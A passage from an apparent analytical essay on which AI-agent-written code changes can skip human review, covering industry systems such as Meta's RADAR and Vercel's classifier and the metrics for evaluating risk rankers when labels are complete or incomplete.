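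Smaller changes are easier to check and to undo. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* describes the software company's AI reviewer, which approves over 19% of changes with no human reviewer. It does not approve large changes, so developers have a reason to split them. But splitting a change can hide a fault that is visible only when someone reads several pieces together. Similarly, Herbold points out that predicting a bug that spans several files prevents the loss only if the prediction flags every file involved, and that cost estimates that ignore this are inaccurate.

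### Capping what the agents submit

The remaining choice is to accept fewer changes. If 60% of changes are worth reviewing and people can review 100 a week, the agents can submit about 167 a week, a cut of more than 80%. Few companies would accept a cut that large, but they could start by dropping the least useful changes. In the example, an average change has a 2% risk. Reviewing it costs $100 and still leaves $500 of expected harm, because reviewers miss half the hazards. The change therefore has to be worth more than $600 to the company, and some of the tidying that agents do may not be worth that much.

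Meta sets a separate daily cap on the number of changes its RACER agent can make with each runbook. According to Adams and colleagues, the caps range from 10 to 2,000, with the highest going to high-volume runbooks that have good safety records. The caps limit how many copies of a mistake can land before someone notices, but they don't make any single change safer. If a mistake goes unnoticed for two days, a faulty runbook could land 20 changes under the lowest cap and 4,000 under the highest.

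A cap of 2,000 changes a day has little to do with how much people can read. Limiting how many unreviewed changes an agent can have open would tie its output more directly to reviewers' capacity, because the agent would have to wait whenever they fell behind. *Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes what can happen without such a limit. At the software company Assembled, engineers often had dozens of changes waiting, and the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to more than 16. An agent could get around the limit by putting more into each change, so the size of each change would need a limit too.

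### How a change passes through RADAR

Meta's RADAR system doesn't put a price on each review when it decides which changes can land without one. It uses a series of checks that Adams and colleagues described in May 2026. For a change written by an AI agent, the process has six stages, and failing a check sends the change to a human reviewer:

1. **Source.** The change must come from an approved source. A RACER runbook also needs its clean 60-day record. Deterministic codemods skip the risk score and AI review because engineers have already approved them.
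2. **Fixed exclusions.** RADAR rejects changes that always need a human review, such as those to open-source code or from blocked runbooks.
3. **Risk score.** The change's Diff Risk Score must be low compared with those of other changes. A cut-off of P20 admits only the safest 20%. This is the stricter standard for most AI sources, while runbooks with strong safety records get P50.
4. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and sorts each edit into safe types, such as formatting or deleting unused code, or risky ones, such as logic errors and security flaws. It must find no risky edits and report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.
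5. **Validation.** Deterministic checks, such as automated tests, must give acceptable results.
6. **Caps and delay.** The runbook must be within its daily limit. The change then waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject it.

The default cut-off for human-written changes is P5. Changes that pass can land immediately and get their human review afterwards, and those that pass a stricter set of checks can skip the later review too. Each organisation within Meta can choose its own cut-offs. One has effectively switched off the risk-score check for automated changes and relies on the AI review.

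RADAR reviewed 535,290 changes and landed 331,720 (62%), handling up to 25,000 in a day. During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk-score cut-off from the 25th percentile to the 50th. RADAR now approves 60.31% of eligible changes, but Adams and colleagues don't give the earlier rate, so the effect of the new cut-off is unclear. Compared with other changes, RADAR-reviewed changes had one-third the revert rate and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

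The paper also claims that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that human-reviewed changes took several times as long to close.

### Why the low incident rate doesn't settle the matter

RADAR's results are good evidence that a company can identify a large group of changes that rarely cause incidents. They can't show that human review of those changes was unnecessary, because RADAR selected them for being low-risk. The changes it rejected got human review and caused incidents at fifty times the rate, but the two groups differed in risk from the start, so comparing them doesn't measure the effect of review.

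Selection alone can produce a large gap. In Meta's 2023 test of the Diff Risk Score model, the riskier half of changes accounted for 88.5% of severe incidents, so the safer half had about one-eighth the rate of severe incidents. RADAR played no part in this difference. The exclusions and the AI review would widen the gap. To learn what human review adds, Meta would need to know how many incidents the same low-risk changes would have caused if people had reviewed them.

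Adams and colleagues write in a footnote that experts examined all the incidents and that "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". If this means a reviewer would not have caught any of them, it is more relevant than the incident rate. But the wording is unclear, and the experts were judging after the fact.

The results also give little information about the decision to relax the cut-off. Adams and colleagues argue that safety held steady, but their rates cover all 535,290 changes, including those that would have passed the stricter cut-off. The running example shows how such an average can mislead. The safest 250 of the 1,000 weekly changes contain about one hazard every 20 weeks, while the safest 500 contain one every week. Moving the cut-off from the 25th percentile to the 50th would double the number of unreviewed changes and multiply the unreviewed hazards by 20.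 Yet the unreviewed half would have only one-nineteenth the hazard rate of the other half. To show the effect of relaxing the cut-off, Meta would need to report incidents separately for changes between the old cut-off and the new one.

Meta could measure what human review adds with a randomized trial that sends half of the eligible changes to people and lets the rest land without them, but incidents may be too rare for this to work well. If other changes cause incidents at the 0.17% rate in the 2023 test, and eligible changes at one-fiftieth of that rate, 535,290 eligible changes would cause about 18 incidents, or 9 in each half. If human review prevented a third of the incidents in its half, the total there would fall from 9 to 6, and chance could easily produce a difference that small. Counting the serious faults that people find in each group would probably be more informative.

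### Low-risk changes with and without review

A fairer comparison would include only changes that a company has already classified as low-risk. Vercel, a web-hosting company, reports one in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*. A language model labels each change in the repository as high or low risk, and low-risk changes can merge without human review. Authors can still request review, and did for 43% of the low-risk changes. Engineers reverted none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and 2 of the 513 that people reviewed.

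This removes much of the selection problem but not all of it, because authors probably asked for reviews when they felt less sure of their work. The sample is also small, at 671 changes. Vercel calculates that the true revert rate for unreviewed changes could be as high as 0.6%, which would be above the break-even probability of 0.4% if each revert represented $50,000 of harm. Most reverts cost far less, but a sample this small could easily miss a rare and serious hazard.

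The classifier flagged 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% could have skipped review unless another rule stopped them. Vercel explains that the model labels a change low-risk if it can't find evidence of risk in the code. This default works poorly for omissions, because a missing permission check may leave nothing in the code to quote as evidence.

Skipping low-risk reviews gave people more time for the remaining changes. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 changes a week to just over 5, and the wait for a first review of large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. The extra time may explain this increase, but so may the warning that the system now posts on each high-risk change. Only one change caused an incident during the trial, and it was flagged as high-risk by the classifier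 and then approved by a person.

Wang reports that Assembled merged 3.5 times as many large changes after an automated reviewer began approving low-risk ones, even though the automated reviewer generally didn't approve large changes. Human reviewers apparently used the time this saved to clear the backlog. This helps output, but it improves safety only if they read the large changes carefully.

Intercom reports that engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones. These rates compare who wrote the changes, not how they were reviewed, and people may have kept the harder work for themselves.

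### A randomized trial of an extra reviewer

The best evidence on adding review comes from a five-week trial at Meta, which Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues ran and described in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*. The trial covered the 5% of changes with the highest Diff Risk Scores. The researchers randomly assigned 7,981 changes to the usual process and 7,813 to a new one called Risky Diff Reviewer.

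Under the new process, the system added a recommended reviewer to each change. The author saw a warning if they tried to land a change that was still high-risk and had no approval from that reviewer or another highly recommended one. The author could then get the approval, add a plan for undoing the change safely, or give a reason and land it anyway.

| Outcome | Relative change under the new process |
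|---|---|
| Changes abandoned | +13.09% |
| Final versions below the high-risk threshold | +9.56% |
| Long comments (200 characters or more) | +9% |
| All comments | +6.18% |
| People commenting | +5.63% |
| Versions per change | +4.89% |
| Time reviewers spent actively looking at the change | +0.97% |
| Time from publication to landing or closing | +0.45% |
| Rejections | No significant difference |

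Because the assignment was random, the new process very likely caused these differences. They are fairly small, though, and all are relative. If authors abandoned 10% of changes under the usual process, for example, they abandoned about 11.3% under the new one. The trial can't separate the effect of the extra reviewer from the effect of the warning.

None of these outcomes shows that review prevented an incident. An author might abandon a dangerous change because a reviewer explained the problem, or abandon a good one because getting approval was too much trouble. More comments could mean a more careful reading or a longer argument about style. A change that ends up below the threshold has a lower score, but its risk may not have fallen. Paraspatki and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are proxies and say they plan to look at longer-term outcomes.

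The 0.97% increase in reading time is surprisingly small for a process that adds a person to every change. Perhaps many of the added reviewers barely looked, or the original reviewers did less because someone else was also reviewing. Engineers had complained that the system often recommended the wrong person, so the researchers built a new recommender that gave more weight to recent, substantial work with the change's author and files. They compared it with the old one in a two-week trial on 5,372 changes from the riskiest 2.5%.

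Reading time rose by 10.79%, and the recommended reviewers made 9.94% more comments and accepted 7.77% more changes. But the total number of comments, the abandonment rate and the share of final versions below the threshold didn't change significantly. Choosing a better reviewer may still raise the catch rate used in the break-even formula, but the trial didn't measure that rate.

### Letting authors review their own changes

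A company can ask the developer who requested a change to check it, as a middle option between a full review by a colleague and no human review. Meta tried this in spring 2026 with ARCTIC, its system for checking code against the developer's intent. When the code closely matches the request and ARCTIC highlights no lines for attention, the developer can confirm that the change is correct and merge it without waiting for a colleague. A colleague reviews some of these changes later.

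Teams volunteered for the rollout. Maddila and colleagues report that change authors confirmed 37% of eligible changes and that 76% of those landed by the faster route. In a typical week, 78 change authors completed the process. Engineers attributed no defects to self-reviewed changes, but they reverted 0.33% of them, compared with 0.17% of standard changes.

The absence of defects is weak evidence, because Maddila and colleagues don't say how many changes went through self-review. A small batch could easily cause no defects by chance. The missing total also makes the 0.33% revert rate hard to interpret, since it could mean 1 change in 300 or 10 in 3,000.

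Still, the doubled revert rate deserves more attention than the zero. ARCTIC offers self-review only for changes that look well aligned and free of obvious problems, so we would expect engineers to revert them less often than other changes, as they did with RADAR. Maddila and colleagues call the rate acceptable for an early version. The higher rate could mean that cautious authors quickly undo their own mistakes, or that colleagues had been catching faults that authors miss.

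ARCTIC may also help authors correct a change before review. The drift score fell 5.76 points more (out of 100) between versions when authors could see it than when they couldn't. But authors chose whether to use the interface that displayed the score, and the evidence of a difference was only marginal in one of the two statistical tests.

### Setting and moving the cut-off

A cut-off can fix either the level of risk that triggers human review or the share of changes reviewed, but not both. A percentile such as P50 exempts half of all changes from review, even if a new model makes every change twice as dangerous. A fixed probability, such as 0.4%, would send more changes to reviewers when the danger rises, but it requires calibrated scores and enough reviewers to handle the extra changes. A team that uses percentiles for convenience should therefore regularly check which probability its cut-off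 represents.

Vercel introduced its cut-off in three phases. The classifier first labelled changes without affecting them, then posted its reasons for engineers to challenge, and finally began approving low-risk changes. The company decided beforehand to stop if the revert rate or the rate of rolled-back deployments tripled, or if engineers came to oppose the system. Setting these limits in advance makes it harder to explain away bad results. But the repository receives over 400 changes a week and normally has a revert rate of 1.7%, so engineers would have to revert more than 20 changes in a week to cross the 5.1% limit. One change that exposed every customer's data would hardly affect the revert rate, so a team also needs a rule for stopping after a single severe event.

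*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* suggests continuous monitoring and a separate check on the decisions that send changes to light or heavy review. Someone also has to be responsible for the rules, since people under pressure to ship faster have a reason to loosen them. Stark explains that at the software company Ona, the head of product design and engineering must approve any change to the criteria or to the AI reviewer's instructions. Replacing the AI model also counts as a policy change, because a different model can let different changes through under the same written rules.

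## Measuring a ranking when the hazardous changes are known

A team that replaces its ranker or moves its cut-off needs to know whether reviewers now find more of the hazards, especially the severe ones. Suppose experts have read every change from a past week and graded the severity of each hazard, so no labels are missing or doubtful. The team can then calculate a score for any ranking, but there are many ways to do so, and which ranker scores better can depend on which reasonable measure the team chooses.

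### A high ROC area with nothing in the first 100 places

The AUC quoted for several risk models is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. To draw the curve, we move the cut-off down the list one place at a time and plot the share of hazardous changes above it against the share of harmless changes above it, which is the false-positive rate. The area is 1 if every hazardous change ranks above every harmless one.

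The ROC area covers every possible cut-off, including hundreds that a team with time to review 100 changes will never use. Suppose two rankers each order the 1,000 weekly changes. Ranker A, from the ten-week calibration example, puts 12 of the 20 hazards in the first 100 places, 3 in the next 100 and the rest lower down. Its area is about 0.86. Ranker B puts 100 harmless changes first and all 20 hazards in places 101 to 120. Each hazard still ranks above 880 of the 980 harmless changes, so the area is 880 ÷ 980, or 0.90. Ranker B has the larger area, but a team that reviewed its first 100 changes would find no hazards.

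A false-positive rate that looks small can also produce many false alarms. Shahini and colleagues note that DeepJIT, the neural bug predictor they tested for calibration, has false-positive rates of 26% to 39%. With 980 harmless changes a week, those rates would produce 255 to 382 false alarms a week.

Hospitals have the same problem with early warning scores, which predict which patients are about to deteriorate. About 2% of patients deteriorate on a given day, the same base rate as in the running example. In *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015) compare two sample scores. The first has an area under the curve of 0.93 and catches 85% of cases, but staff would have to check nine patients for each true case. The second has an area of 0.88 and catches 70% of cases, with only three checks for each true case.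 They recommend reporting the share of cases caught and the number of checks per true case at each cut-off that staff might use.

The ROC area is more useful early in a ranker's development, when nobody has set a review budget. It also allows rough comparisons between codebases with different base rates, because a random order averages 0.5 in all of them.

### Average precision

Average precision gives more weight to the top of the list. At the place of each hazardous change, we calculate the precision so far, then take the average:

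average precision = sum of precision at each hazardous change ÷ number of hazardous changes

Suppose a ranker orders ten changes, and experts grade their severity from 0 (harmless) to 3. The grades, from first place to last, are 0, 3, 0, 1, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0. Reviewers who read the first five changes find two of the three hazards, so precision at five is 0.40 and recall at five is 0.67. The hazards are in places 2, 4 and 7, so average precision is (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/7) ÷ 3, or 0.476.

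Average precision roughly summarises a plot of precision against recall. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend that plot for rare events because it shows what fraction of the flagged items are true positives. For a random order, the area under the plot equals the base rate. An average precision of 0.20 would therefore be ten times the chance level in the running example, but hardly better than chance on the Apache data, where about 19% of changes introduced bugs.

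*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the precision-recall area can unduly favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more frequent. It disputes the common belief that this measure is always a better choice than the ROC area for rare events. In code review, the precision-recall area could favour a ranker that improves only on payment code, where hazards are common, over one that improves on areas where they are rare.

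Average precision also fails to separate Rankers A and B clearly, even though A finds 12 hazards and B finds none. If A's hazards are evenly spaced within each stretch of the list, A scores about 0.11 and B scores 0.09, which is the right order but a small gap.

### Discounted gain

Average precision does not depend on severity. If the grade-3 and grade-1 changes in the list of ten swap places, average precision stays at 0.476, even though the worst hazard drops from second place to fourth.

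Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002), in *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques*, developed a measure that would register the swap. They designed it for search results, where some documents are more relevant than others and people are less likely to reach the ones lower down. Each item earns a gain based on its grade, divided by a number that grows with its place. A common modern version of this discounted cumulative gain (DCG) is:

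DCG = Σ (2^gᵢ − 1) ÷ log₂(i + 1)

Here gᵢ is the severity grade of the change in place i, so grades 1, 2 and 3 earn gains of 1, 3 and 7. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible order gives the normalized form, which runs from 0 to 1. For the list of ten changes:

- Original order: 7 ÷ log₂ 3 + 1 ÷ log₂ 5 + 3 ÷ log₂ 8 ≈ 5.85
- Best possible order: 7 ÷ log₂ 2 + 3 ÷ log₂ 3 + 1 ÷ log₂ 4 ≈ 9.39
- Normalized gain: 5.85 ÷ 9.39 ≈ 0.62

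After the swap, DCG falls to 4.65 and the normalized gain to 0.49.

Anyone who reports this measure should also give the formula. Järvelin and Kekäläinen used the grade itself as the gain and divided it by the logarithm of the rank, with no discount at rank 1. With base-2 logarithms, their version gives 0.75 and 0.57 for the same two lists.

A team can also choose the gains. In the modern version, a grade-3 hazard counts seven times as much as a grade-1 hazard, which is far too little if grade 3 means a fatal overdose and grade 1 means a short outage. A team that has already assigned numbers to severity levels can use those as the gains.

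### Whether the discount suits a fixed budget

The logarithmic discount makes sense for readers who might stop anywhere in the list, but not for a team that reads exactly 100 changes a week. That team reads a hazard whether it is in place 1 or place 100, and misses it in place 101. Yet the discount reduces a hazard's gain by 37% between places 1 and 2, and by only 0.2% between places 100 and 101. Even in place 1,000, a hazard still gets a tenth of its full gain.

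The discount can therefore favour the wrong list. Suppose reviewers have time for five of ten changes, with one hazard of each grade:

| Places of the grade-3, grade-2 and grade-1 hazards | Normalized gain | Hazards found in five readings |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 6 and 7 | 0.89 | 1 of 3 |
| 3, 4 and 5 | 0.55 | 3 of 3 |

A larger logarithm base doesn't solve the problem. In the original version, the discount starts only after the place equal to the base, so Järvelin and Kekäläinen suggest a larger base to model more patient readers. With a base of 100, the first 100 places would count equally, but a hazard in place 1,000 would still count two-thirds as much.

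Their simpler measure, without a discount, suits this team better. It adds up the gains within the review budget and divides by the best possible total. For the original list of ten, with a budget of five readings, the result is 8 ÷ 11, or 73%. Swapping the grade-3 and grade-1 changes makes no difference, because reviewers read both. With a budget of three readings, the swap would reduce the result from 64% to 9%.

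Discounting is reasonable when the number of changes reviewers read varies a lot from week to week. It also suits changes that have already landed, because reviewers reach a hazard near the top of the list sooner, so it does damage for less time.

### Counting the lines people read

The measures so far treat every change as taking equally long to read. Bug-prediction researchers, who usually count lines instead, use three main measures.

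Recall at 20% effort is the share of buggy changes that people find by working down the ranked list until they have read 20% of all changed lines. Fu and Menzies (2017), in *Revisiting Unsupervised Learning for Defect Prediction*, trace the 20% to a finding that a fifth of files contain about 80% of defects, but they add that the number isn't special. A review team should instead use the share of changed lines it has time to read.

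Popt covers the whole list. It uses a chart with the share of lines read along the bottom and the share of buggy changes found up the side. The best possible order puts changes with the most bugs per line first, and the worst reverses it. If S is the area under each curve, then:

Popt = 1 − (S(best) − S(ranker)) ÷ (S(best) − S(worst))

A random order has a Popt of about 0.5. According to *Bringing Order Amidst Chaos* (2025), Popt is hard to interpret because doubling it doesn't double the benefit to the user.

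Popt and recall at 20% can rank the same two reading orders differently. Suppose four changes have 10, 20, 30 and 40 lines, and the shortest and longest are buggy. Reading from shortest to longest finds one of the two bugs within 20% of the lines. Reading the 40-line change first, then the rest from shortest to longest, finds none within that limit because the first change exceeds it. But the long-first order has a Popt of 0.77, compared with 0.62 for the shortest-first order, because it finds both bugs after 50 lines rather than 100.

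The third measure is the number of false alarms before the first hit. Huang, Xia and Lo (2018) used it in *Revisiting supervised and unsupervised models for effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction* to check whether people are likely to tolerate a ranker. It is a weak safety measure because a ranker that puts one trivial hazard first gets a perfect score, wherever it ranks the other hazards.

### Can sorting by size beat a trained model?

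In *Effort-aware just-in-time defect prediction*, Yang and colleagues (2016) got surprisingly good results on these measures by sorting changes on one feature at a time, lowest values first. This simple method needs no labels or training. One of the best features was the length of the edited files before the change. The theory is that small files have more bugs per line. Yang and colleagues compared these rankings with trained models, including EALR, a regression from Kamei and colleagues that predicts bugs per line.

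The data were 227,417 changes from six open-source projects, and between 5% and 36% of each project's changes introduced bugs. In the tests that kept changes in date order, sorting by file length found an average of 43% of the buggy changes within 20% of the lines, compared with 31% for EALR, a trained model. Sorting by file length also had a higher Popt, 0.71 compared with 0.58.

Fu and Menzies reproduced these figures almost exactly but disagreed with the conclusion. When they looked at each project separately, about half of the twelve simple sorts had worse recall than the best trained model, and a team without labels couldn't know which ones to avoid. They built OneWay, which uses past labels only to choose one of the twelve. It had an average recall of 42% and a Popt of 0.69, well ahead of EALR. But a team that always sorted by file length would have done about as well, which weakens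 this evidence for using labels. Trained models had clearly better precision, with a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) averaging 46% compared with OneWay's 19%.

Huang and colleagues explained where the high recall came from. Sorting by file length tends to put short changes first, so many more of them fit into 20% of the lines. They also tested CBS+, the two-stage sorting method mentioned earlier. The table shows averages across the six projects when reviewers stop at 20% of the lines:

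| Method | Buggy changes found | Share of all changes read | Precision | False alarms before first hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by file length | 42.8% | 59.9% | 15.9% | 53 |
| OneWay | 42.2% | 52.3% | 18.6% | 65 |
| EALR | 31.0% | 33.3% | 20.1% | 1 |
| CBS+ | 46.6% | 33.1% | 28.1% | 1 |

The share of changes read matters most for a team whose budget is a number of changes. Reading 60% of the changes at random finds about 60% of the buggy ones, so sorting by file length does worse than chance by that standard. EALR is also slightly worse than chance, and only CBS+ is clearly better. For a budget counted in lines, sorting by file length is still a good method, because random reading would find only about 20% of the buggy changes.

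The true effort of reading is somewhere between those two counts. Reviewers who sort by file length would open about 516 changes in a typical two-month test period, compared with 223 for EALR. If each change takes five minutes to open and understand before anyone reads a line, the extra changes add about 24 hours of work.

The choice of measure also affects how CBS+ compares with the simple sorts. Huang and colleagues found that OneWay and sorting by file length had better Popt over the whole list, but CBS+ did better when they stopped counting at 20% of the lines. CBS+ finds many bugs early, but it puts large suspicious changes in the middle of the list, and these take a long time to review. CBS+ is therefore the better choice for a team that will never read that far.

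As Yang and colleagues claimed, a simple sort can find more bugs per line read than a respected trained model, but this doesn't hold for CBS+ or when the budget is counted in changes. All three papers used the same human-written code from 1996 to 2010 and counted every bug-introducing change equally, so none of them shows which method is best at finding the most dangerous changes. Sorting by size is still worth including in any test, because a trained ranker that can't beat it on the team's own budget isn't worth maintaining.

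### Three figures for a review team

For a team with a fixed budget, three figures are probably enough: severity-weighted recall, the worst missed change, and reviewer time per hazardous change found. Severity-weighted recall is the undiscounted gain measure with the team's own severity numbers:

severity-weighted recall = total severity of hazardous changes reviewed ÷ total severity of all hazardous changes

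Suppose 2 of the 20 weekly hazards have a severity of 1,000, 6 have a severity of 100 and 12 have a severity of 20. Reviewers spend 2,500 minutes a week on 100 changes. Ranker C leads them to one hazard of severity 1,000, three of severity 100 and eight of severity 20. Ranker D leads them to two of severity 1,000, four of severity 100 and two of severity 20.

| Measure | Ranker C | Ranker D |
|---|---|---|
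| Hazardous changes found | 12 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Severity-weighted recall | 51% | 86% |
| Severity of the worst missed change | 1,000 | 100 |
| Reviewer minutes per hazardous change found | 208 | 313 |

Ranker D is better for safety even though it finds fewer hazards and takes more time per hazard. But a single week is weak evidence. With 12 of 20 hazards found, the 95% confidence interval for ordinary recall is about 39% to 78%, and severity-weighted recall can be even less certain because a few changes dominate it. Teams should pool several weeks of data and run both rankers on the same changes.

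The worst missed change is worth reporting separately because a total can hide it. If severity runs only from 1 to 7, a ranker that finds nineteen hazards of severity 3 and misses one of severity 7 still has a weighted recall of 89%. Engineers who read the missed change may also discover why it ranked so low, which they couldn't learn from an average. But the worst miss tends to be more severe over longer periods because there are more changes to miss, so comparisons need periods of equal length.

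Reviewer time should be measured from records of how long people spent reading, not estimated from the size of the change. In *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests*, Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues (2026) found that information available at submission, including size, only modestly explained the number of comments and the time to merge. They think reviewers' availability and team habits play a major role. Time to merge also includes hours when nobody is looking at the change, so the active viewing time that Meta recorded in its reviewer trial is a better measure.

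Time per hazardous change mainly helps a team decide whether more review is worthwhile. It is less useful for judging a ranker over time because, like precision, it depends on the base rate. If the generator improves and hazards become rarer, the time per hazardous change rises even if the ranking is as good as before.

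## Measuring a ranking when it is uncertain which changes were hazardous

Few teams can have experts read every change from a past week, so the records nearly always leave some doubt about which changes were hazardous. Sometimes nobody examined a change, two examiners disagreed about it, or the team has only a model's estimate of the probability that it was hazardous. Each case needs its own treatment. The most common shortcut is to count every doubtful change as safe, which can make the better of two rankers look worse.

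### Counting unread changes as safe

Suppose the team in the running example is considering a new ranker. The old and new rankers share 60 changes in their top 100, and 8 of those are hazardous. The 40 changes that only the old ranker places in its top 100 include 4 hazards, and the 40 that only the new ranker places in its top 100 include 7. The new ranker is better, but reviewers have read only the old ranker's top 100.

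| | Old ranker | New ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards in the first 100 places | 12 | 15 |
| True recall | 60% | 75% |
| Hazards on record in the first 100 places | 12 | 8 |
| Recall if unread changes count as safe | 100% | 67% |

Search engine researchers have the same difficulty. They usually collect the top results from several systems into a pool and have people judge only those. Buttcher, Clarke and colleagues point out in *Reliable Information Retrieval Evaluation With Incomplete and Biased Judgements* that this method is inherently biased against any system that did not contribute to the pool. The bias is probably worse in code review, because the pool usually comes from only the ranker already in use.

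### Scores that leave out unread changes

One response is to calculate a score from the examined changes alone. Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, proposed a measure called bpref (short for binary preference), which penalises a ranking whenever an item known to be irrelevant comes above a relevant one. For code review:

bpref = (1 ÷ R) × sum over known hazards of (1 − harmless changes ranked above it ÷ R)

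Here R is the number of known hazards, and only the first R changes that examiners found harmless count towards the penalty. Unread changes don't affect the score, wherever they are ranked. With one or two known hazards the score is very coarse, so Buckley and Voorhees also use a version, bpref-10, which replaces the inner R with R + 10 and counts the first R + 10 harmless changes.

A condensed list is simpler. The team deletes the unread changes from the ranking, renumbers the rest, and calculates average precision or any other measure as usual.

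The list of ten changes from the previous section shows how these methods differ. Its hazards were in places 2, 4 and 7. Suppose nobody examined the changes in places 1, 4 and 6, so the records contain two hazards instead of three:

| Measure | With three changes unread | With every change read |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision, unread changes counted as safe | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Average precision, condensed list | 0.75 | 0.48 |
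| bpref | 0.50 | 0.33 |

None of the three gives the same value it would with full labels. They are still useful if they put competing rankers in the right order, and researchers have mostly tested whether they do.

Buckley and Voorhees took search results that people had already judged, deleted judgments at random, and checked whether each measure still ranked the search systems in the same order. They compared the orders with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for random ones. For the measure bpref-10, tau stayed above 0.9 until only half the judgments remained in the noisiest of the three collections, and until only a quarter remained in another. Tau generally fell sooner for the standard measures.

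Average precision on condensed lists did even better than bpref when most judgments were missing. Sakai and Kando (2007), in *A Further Note on Alternatives to Bpref*, counted how many of 120 pairs of search systems each measure separated with statistical significance. Average precision separated 77 pairs with all the judgments but only 13 with a random tenth of them. With that tenth, bpref separated 47 pairs and average precision on condensed lists separated 63.

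These results depend on the surviving judgments being a random sample. Buckley and Voorhees say bpref is valid if, at any given place in a system's list, relevant and irrelevant items are equally likely to have a judgment. They warn that a sufficiently novel system might not meet this condition.

Condensing a ranked list, which means removing the changes nobody has read, works badly when a team has read only the old ranker's first 100 changes. The new ranker's condensed list contains those same 100 changes in a different order. It omits the 7 hazards that only the new ranker would have brought to reviewers, so the test measures only how well the new ranker orders the old ranker's top 100. Bpref has the same problem, and neither measure can correct for a review record that one of the competing rankers created.

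### Best and worst cases

Another approach is to calculate the score twice, once counting every unread change as safe and once counting every unread change as hazardous. The new ranker's first 100 places contain 8 known hazards and 40 unread changes, so its precision is between 8% and 48%. The old ranker's precision is 12%, which falls within that range, so the records aren't enough to determine which ranker is better.

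Rank-biased precision, from Moffat and Zobel (2008), in *Rank-Biased Precision for Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, makes such bounds easy to calculate for a whole list. It assumes that a reader who has finished one item goes on to the next with a fixed probability p:

rank-biased precision = (1 − p) × Σ rᵢ × pⁱ⁻¹

Here rᵢ is 1 if the item in place i is relevant (or hazardous) and 0 if it isn't. An unread change in place i could be either, so it adds (1 − p) × pⁱ⁻¹ to the gap between the bounds. For the list of ten with three unread changes, the bounds at p = 0.8 are 0.21 and 0.58, and the true value is 0.31.

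A reader with p = 0.99 reads 100 changes on average, much like the team in the running example. But the changes ranked below the hundredth then have 37% of the total weight, so if nobody has read any of them, the bounds are 0.37 apart.

Such wide bounds are too pessimistic, because it is implausible that all 900 low-ranked changes are hazardous. Park's *Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Precision* instead gives each unread item the same probability q of being relevant and calculates the mean and variance of what the unread items add to the score. If q is 1% and the changes are independent, the 900 unread changes add about 0.004, and rarely more than 0.01. In Park's simulations, both the mean and the standard deviation shrank almost in proportion as the ranking got better at putting relevant items first.

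This reduces the gap from 0.37 to about 0.01, but only because we assumed that q was 1%. A team that has never read a low-ranked change has no evidence for that assumption.

### When examiners disagree

A disputed change differs from an unread one because someone has looked at it, and the disagreement is informative. In the earlier example, two experts each marked 20 of the 1,000 weekly changes as hazardous, with 10 in common. Suppose the ranker's top 100 contains 9 of the 10 changes that both experts marked, 3 of the 10 that only the first marked, and 6 of the 10 that only the second marked.

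| Changes counted as hazardous | Recall |
|---|---|
| Those the first expert marked | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Those the second expert marked | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| Those both experts marked | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Those either expert marked | 18 of 30 (60%) |

Reporting only the changes that both experts marked could overstate how well the ranker finds hazards, even though those labels look the most trustworthy. Hazards that two people spot independently are probably more obvious, and a ranker may also find them easier, so the 90% could be too high. If one ranker beats another under each expert's labels separately, the team can choose the better one without settling the experts' disagreements.

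A third option is to average the labels, so that a change one expert marked counts as half a hazard. *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues, 2024) defines a document's relevance as the average rating that human raters would give it. Averaging suits search, where people want different things from the same query. It also suits disputes about severity, such as whether an eight-minute outage is bad enough to count, but not disputes about facts. If one expert can show that any logged-in user can open a patient's file, the change is hazardous and the other expert missed it. Experts can separate the two kinds of dispute by discussing the disputed changes before the labels are averaged.

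### When a change has only a probability

Sometimes the team has a probability that each change was hazardous, either from a model or from experts who would rather say "about 30%" than yes or no. The team can compute some measures directly from these probabilities. For example, expected precision in the first 100 places is the sum of the probabilities there divided by 100, even if the changes depend on one another.

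Expected discounted gain is also a simple sum, but it has to be calculated by averaging the gains, not the grades. Suppose a change is equally likely to have a severity grade of 0 or 3. The common formula converts those grades to gains of 0 and 7, so the expected gain is 3.5. Averaging the grades first gives 1.5, which converts to a gain of only about 1.8.

Recall doesn't work this way because its denominator, the total number of hazards, is also uncertain. Suppose there are two independent changes, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 of being hazardous, and time to review only the likelier one. Dividing the expected number of hazards reviewed by the expected total gives 0.9 ÷ 1.0, or 0.90. To get the true expected recall, we have to go through the possible outcomes:

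| Hazardous changes | Probability | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one reviewed | 0.81 | 1 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| Only the one not reviewed | 0.01 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.09 | Undefined |

Given that at least one change is hazardous, expected recall is (0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.5) ÷ 0.91, or 0.94.

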